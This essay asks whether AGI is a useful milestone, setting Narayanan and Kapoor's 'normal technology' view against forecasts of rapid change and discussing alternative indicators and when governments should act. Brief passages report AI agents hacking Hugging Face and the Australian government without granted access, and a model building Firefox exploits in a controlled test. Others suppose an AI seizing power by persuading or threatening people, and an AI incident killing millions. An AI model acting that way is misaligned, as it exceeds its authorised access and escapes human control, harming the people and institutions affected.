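AI that fell far short of doing most paid work might still start a feedback loop in AI research, and AI that could do most paid work might change the economy only slowly. Either possibility makes it doubtful that the human-level threshold is worth waiting for. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AGI isn't a milestone at all. In their view, a company's announcement that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, would give businesses, governments and safety researchers no new reason to act.

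### Why AGI would be unlike a nuclear test

Many people in AI treat AGI as the goal of a new Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI lacks two features of the bomb. Nobody who watched a nuclear explosion could doubt that the weapon worked, and its effects were immediate, since it helped to end a war and then reshaped world politics.

To show why AGI would be harder to recognise, they imagine a much better version of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025 that could search the web and use software tools as it reasoned. It always finds the right web page and can download and run any program. Language models play chess poorly by themselves, but this system can beat someone at chess by downloading a chess engine. Some definitions would count it as AGI, even though it couldn't learn from experience without retraining and would probably fail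 at many real jobs. No visible event would mark the day it qualified. More than a year later, the argument over whether Astra was AGI went much as this example suggests.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI to have immediate effects, because diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, takes time. People have to build useful products, train staff, reorganise work and settle legal questions. Even in the industrial revolution, growth averaged less than 3 per cent a year, and it changed the world because it continued for decades. They also doubt that AGI would cause sudden mass unemployment, because people move to other work as machines make the old work cheap.

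They then separate ability from power. A model might be very good at running an electricity grid, but it has no power over one until somebody connects it and lets it issue commands. They therefore reject the idea that people can no longer stay in control once AI passes a certain level of ability. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest, because hundreds of thousands of people in private companies understand the technology and the knowledge spreads quickly.

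They reach this conclusion because people care about AGI for its effects but have to define it by a machine's properties, and those properties don't determine the effects. People would be able to tell whether a system was AGI in the sense that matters only after its effects had appeared.

This is a good argument against taking company announcements seriously. It is a weaker argument that no important threshold exists, because people can cross an important threshold without noticing it at the time. For example, the feedback loop in AI research could become strong enough to sustain its own acceleration while its early effects were still too small to see.

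Ability and power are also harder to separate in practice. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the AI risk firm Gladstone AI, told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that AI agents had already hacked the AI company Hugging Face and the Australian government. Nobody had decided to give them that access. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better security would have stopped the agents. Perhaps it would have, but how much security people need depends on how able the agents are.

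In *Import AI 480*, Jack Clark of Anthropic (2026) writes that the singularity is in its early stages. He defines it as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. His example is a quantum computing conjecture, open since 2008, which an AI system proved during the third day of a run. A proof-checking program then accepted every step. The definition is useful because people can apply it while the change is happening, but it is very loose, since no one has been able to follow all of science for a long time. A better test would be whether specialists can still follow their own field, and this may be tested first in mathematics.

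### "Unless and until"

Narayanan defended this view again in July 2026 in a lecture at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He describes four stages between a technical advance and its full effect, with programming as his example:

1. **Capabilities:** the models get better, which is happening fast.
2. **Products:** coding agents turn the models' abilities into something programmers can use.
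3. **Early adoption:** programmers find out which ways of working produce reliable software.
4. **Adaptation:** firms and whole industries reorganise themselves around the technology.

He thinks adaptation takes decades and hasn't really begun, even in software. He speculates that when it does, firms may write their own software instead of buying it, which may leave software companies with little to do.

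His historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electrical power source and left everything else alone, which didn't work. The benefits came once owners took advantage of being able to send electricity anywhere, and laid out the factory to suit an assembly line. That also required new ways of hiring and training workers, and new labour laws. The process took 40 years. He expects the same of AI agents, which companies advertise as drop-in replacements for workers.

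Although Narayanan calls AI "normal", he describes it as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is enough to meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. He and the people who expect an upheaval therefore agree about the size of the change more than the word "normal" suggests. They disagree mainly about whether it will take decades or a few years.

In the lecture, Narayanan also says that the normal-technology view is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly makes better AI. He adds that even then, no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. The first claim makes the view a forecast about a world without an intelligence explosion, so the slow spread of electricity can't show whether we live in that world.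 METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is more relevant. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) cites the report's guess that perhaps 80 per cent of the company's current acceleration is due to AI.

Narayanan argues that individual workers would lose less by wrongly accepting his view than by wrongly rejecting it. Those who rush to get rich before their skills become worthless may waste the best years in history for building skills that AI would amplify. But workers could also spend those years on skills that machines soon master. His advice depends on how likely each outcome is, which is the question in dispute.

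### Could AI do the work of adoption?

Engineers and managers had to work out where to put electric motors slowly, one factory at a time. AI that could do most office work could itself draw up the new layout, write the software, retrain the staff and draft the answers to the regulator. No earlier technology could do this, which is a serious reason to doubt that the 40-year delay will repeat.

How much time it would save depends on how much of the delay is work. Suppose that three-quarters of the 40 years went on work that AI could do ten times as fast. The rest went on waiting, for example for old buildings to wear out or parliaments to pass laws. Adoption would then take

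40 × (0.25 + 0.75 ÷ 10) = 13 years.

With infinitely fast AI it would still take 10 years. If only half the time was work, it would take 22 years with AI ten times as fast. Nobody has measured what share of the time was work for electricity, let alone for AI, so a careful person could expect it to take one decade or several.

Established firms don't have to adapt at all if new ones replace them. Suppose firms built around AI have 1 per cent of a market, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's doubles each year. They pass half the market after

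log₂(99) ≈ 6.6 years.

If the ratio grows by only 20 per cent a year, they need about 25 years. The speed of diffusion therefore depends on the size of AI's advantage, so estimates that simply copy the timetable of an older technology are unreliable. New firms can't do this everywhere. A start-up can undercut a software company fairly easily, but it can't open a hospital without a licence.

Hospitals also provide one of Narayanan and Kapoor's best examples. Epic, which sells medical records software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why AI methods spread decades late in fields where errors are dangerous. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply by the blogger Scott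 Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, quotes the passage but takes the opposite view of AI.

The sepsis tool is good evidence that tests can mislead and that hospitals have reason to be slow, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. A fixed formula that outputs a risk score can't detect that it is failing in a new hospital, find out why and correct itself, while a machine as capable as a good doctor presumably could. The hospital would still want to see it work on real patients for some time before trusting it. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, superintelligence would follow about a year after AI that can replace a company's programmers, and hospitals would still be testing one system when a far more capable one existed.

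AI may be adopted fastest within the AI industry itself, where adoption matters most for an intelligence explosion. Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. The industry has few regulators and is eager to automate, and a company whose suppliers automate too slowly can try to do their work itself. Some of this looks optimistic for chip factories and power stations, but it seems right for software research. If so, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not protect against an intelligence explosion.

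The economist and blogger Noah Smith reads the history of electricity differently from Narayanan. He cites research showing that once a technology becomes worth adopting in a particular place, its effect on productivity there is very fast and soon over. He writes that each invention creates "a whole bunch of little local Singularities". Both accounts could be true. If 40 industries each convert within two years, and one starts every year, the economy as a whole takes 41 years to convert and changes gradually. AGI would be different if it made all 40 industries worth converting at about the same time.

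Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the technology itself. The two electricity analogies support their view. The past can't settle which analogy fits, but a few years of watching firms that try to run on AI might.

### Stopping at AGI

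A different reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor should be arguing about superintelligence (ASI) rather than AGI. In August 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, sorted opinions into *The Three AI Pills*, after the slang in which a "pilled" person has accepted some idea. The AI pill is accepting what current systems can do. The AGI pill is the belief that AI will be able to do a lot more, including most digital work. The ASI pill is the belief that within our lifetimes AI will do approximately everything better than people. Mowshowitz accepts all three. He thinks refusing the AGI pill is plainly wrong, but his main complaint about people who accept it and not the ASI pill is that they expect daily life to go on much as before, differing from today's only as much as today's differs from life in 1926.

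This bears on the claim that displaced workers will move to other tasks. He writes that a superintelligence takes your job and then the new job you switch into, unless the job needs a human. If so, past cases of workers finding new tasks are no guide, because in every one people learned the new work faster than machines did.

Mowshowitz also says that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what AI will be able to do. The economists who forecast growth of only about 4 per cent, even assuming rapid AI progress, are evidence against this claim. He might reply that they hadn't really accepted the assumption, but he could say that whatever they answered.

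In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams lists beliefs common in AI safety circles: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world shortly after arriving, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to do so. Each belief combines a direction with a speed. Much of the normal-technology case concerns speed. Someone could accept all of its arguments about speed and still think that society is heading towards machines far more capable than people, only with more time to prepare.

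### Does it matter whether progress is explosive?

Smith's essay of November 20, 2026, questions whether the intelligence explosion is a useful way to think about safety. Many policy proposals aim to slow AI so that safety research can catch up. Smith thinks this wouldn't work against an explosion. If an explosion starts at some level of ability, halving the speed of progress would delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he agrees with Vinge that competition makes a halt impossible, although he is more hopeful than Vinge about a slowdown.

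He also sees little difference between an explosion and current progress. In about three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an explosion. If progress continues at its present steady rate, he expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within fairly few years and to look godlike within our lifetimes.

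If Smith is right, the cosmic reading of AGI doesn't depend on a feedback loop, and the dispute about whether one is starting gets more attention than it deserves. But his argument about delay is weaker than it seems. Halving the speed doubles the time that remains, and two extra years would help a government that needs two years to train inspectors, or a company that needs a year to secure its data centres, though they do little good if nobody uses them. Speed also matters because, if models improve gradually, people can find a dangerous fault in one model before building the next, whereas in a real explosion they might not get that chance. Smith allows for this when he says that slowing down might work in a world of steady progress, so whether a feedback loop is starting, a question he finds unhelpful, affects which policies make sense.

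### What would it take to build a Dyson sphere?

Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho, both of Epoch AI, find it quite plausible that AI would soon surpass human experts once it automated AI research. But in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), they point out that people tend to assume that radical new technologies would follow such an explosion. They quote Cotra's claim that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. This assumes that the main thing missing is enough clever workers. Denain and Ho think the debate lacks work on how hard the technologies would be to build.

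They propose choosing one technology and defining it exactly, stating what the AI can do and how much of it there is, and then estimating the time or resources needed. They don't carry out the estimate for a Dyson sphere, a vast set of collectors around a star that captures most of its light. A rough calculation shows why somebody should. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶, so energy use would have to double

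log₂(4 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 44 times.

Forty-four doublings would take 44 years at one a year, but less than three and a half years at one every four weeks. Denain and Ho cite Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robots could double in weeks. Covering deserts with panels is much easier than taking planets apart for materials, so there is no reason to assume the same pace would hold for all 44 doublings. The timing depends on mining, manufacturing and transport at least as much as on intelligence.

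Denain and Ho argue that a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do is enough to answer the objection that nobody can predict what it would do. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build nanotechnology in a few years, then cleverer ones could too. They also give examples of engineering successfully worked out on paper, though they admit to choosing ones that worked. In 1903, for instance, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space and gunpowder couldn't, 41 years before a rocket got there. But showing that something is possible is much easier than showing when it will happen, which is what anyone planning for the years after AGI wants to know.

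### What to watch instead of AGI

Cotra tries to avoid the term "AGI", which she thinks is easy to water down. In January 2026 she proposed a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, along with the chips, power stations, robots and factories that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, put up buildings, repair the grid, and find new materials when the old ones ran out. She thinks such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist by early 2036.

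The definition is hard to weaken, and it is relevant to the worst outcome, because AI that killed everybody before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. The definition requires deployment as well as ability, so machines that could run the power stations don't count while people still run the stations and no robots are in place. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects companies to automate the whole chain as soon as they can, and anyone who thinks they won't has a substantive disagreement with her.

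However, self-sufficiency would come far too late to serve as a warning. AI might seize power while it still depended on people for physical work, by persuading or threatening them, and Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. She also thinks there will probably be a period when nobody is sure how essential the few remaining humans in the chain are. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same fault in AGI. An observer could still learn something by recording each year which links in the chain need people.

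Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do and can also do useful things they can't. They say a good definition must be achievable, consistent and measurable. They argue that OpenAI's definition isn't measurable because testing performance means testing an ever-growing list of jobs. The obvious measure of adaptability is how quickly a system learns a new task.

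Measuring how fast machines learn would show whether people could keep moving to new work ahead of them, the point on which Mowshowitz and Narayanan differ most. It might do so early, before the new jobs existed in large numbers. A tester could take tasks invented after a model's training and compare how many hours of practice the model and a human trainee need to reach a professional's standard. Cotra lists learning on the job among the things AI agents still do worse than people. The new definition still has the old problem, though, because somebody has to decide what counts as "anything important".

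Nadella's test, growth of 10 per cent a year, measures the effect that Narayanan and Kapoor care about. It gives little warning, because the change is well under way by the time a statistical office reports such a year. China has also grown that fast by catching up with richer countries, so the test would have to be met by the leading economies for several years running. Official statistics can also miss AI's effects. Epoch AI estimates that they understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the chipmaker Nvidia's US-generated income, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Denain and Ho note that measured real growth could even fall during what everyone would recognise as an explosion.

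At the other extreme, one could watch for particular dangerous abilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Whether or not GLM 5.3 is AGI, browser makers should get fixes to users faster, and developers should test for such abilities before releasing a model that they can't take back. The weakness of this approach is that testers find only the dangers they think to look for.

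Some of the latest proposals measure progress inside the AI companies. *Being Against Handoverism* describes a call from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, for governments to receive reports on how much of the work of improving AI the companies have automated. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has improved during the initial stage of training, and *AI #196* reports that OpenAI wants other companies to do the same so that everyone can use the figure to pace progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between eight equally likely words. The figure is available early and is hard to dispute, but it leaves out everything a model learns in later training, and nobody can convert it into a list of what the model can do.

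| What to watch | What it would reveal | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability | Whether AI can do one kind of harm, and how cheaply | Before release, if anyone tests | Misses untested dangers |
| Share of AI research that AI does | How close a feedback loop is | Monthly, inside companies | Companies rate themselves |
| Speed of learning new work | Whether people can stay ahead by changing jobs | Possibly years before mass automation | Needs a supply of new tasks |
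| Growth of 10 per cent | Whether AI has changed the whole economy | After the change | Statistics may miss it |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Whether AI could survive without people | Very late | Nobody can test it directly |

### When should a government act?

A government might forbid companies to train more powerful AI systems until outside inspectors have approved their safety measures. If it needs two years to pass the law and train the inspectors, it has to begin two years before AI crosses a given threshold to have the rule in force by then.

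If the threshold is AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, the experts' median of 2050 (if it happens this century) means a government should start preparing in 2048. Cotra's forecast for a self-sufficient population means starting by 2034. *Quickly, There's No Time*, another of Mowshowitz's newsletters, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at slightly under 50 per cent. A government that cared about that threshold would already be late. If it used Nadella's test, it would start after the first year of 10 per cent growth and have its inspectors ready three years into the boom. If it waited for a company to declare AGI, the company would decide when preparations began.

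The choice also affects how much a government should be willing to pay. If a policy would prevent half of some possible loss, it is worth its cost when

probability of the loss × ½ × size of the loss > cost.

Mowshowitz thinks that expecting AGI is enough to justify nearly every policy governments were seriously considering in August 2026, such as safety testing, audits and disclosure, because these cost little. Expensive policies, such as an international pause in AI development, need the belief that superintelligence may come soon. Some invented figures show roughly how this division works, assuming each policy would halve the expected loss. If AI-assisted crime could cause a loss of $1 trillion, testing that costs $10 billion is worth it when the loss has more than a 2 per cent chance of happening, but a pause that costs $500 billion is worth it only if the loss is certain. If the possible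 loss is $100 trillion, a little less than everything the world produces in a year, the same pause is worth it at anything over 1 per cent. A government can therefore start testing models before it settles the argument about superintelligence, but it can't avoid the argument for long if it is considering a pause.

Some politicians want to act before any threshold is reached. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said that it "can't wait until 2027". A ban needs a definition of what it forbids, so whoever drafted the bill would still have to set a threshold.

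In their interview with Shapira, Edouard Harris and his brother Jeremie, the two founders of Gladstone AI, predict that an AI incident will kill people before governments act on any of these measures. Jeremie Harris gives the example of 93 million people losing power for a month and two million of them dying, after which the American and Chinese presidents would agree to slow down. Everybody would notice such an event at once, unlike the arrival of AGI, but it is also the most harmful signal to wait for. Even then, Jeremie Harris says, neither side would have the technology to check with confidence that the other had stopped, so work on that technology has to begin before the disaster.
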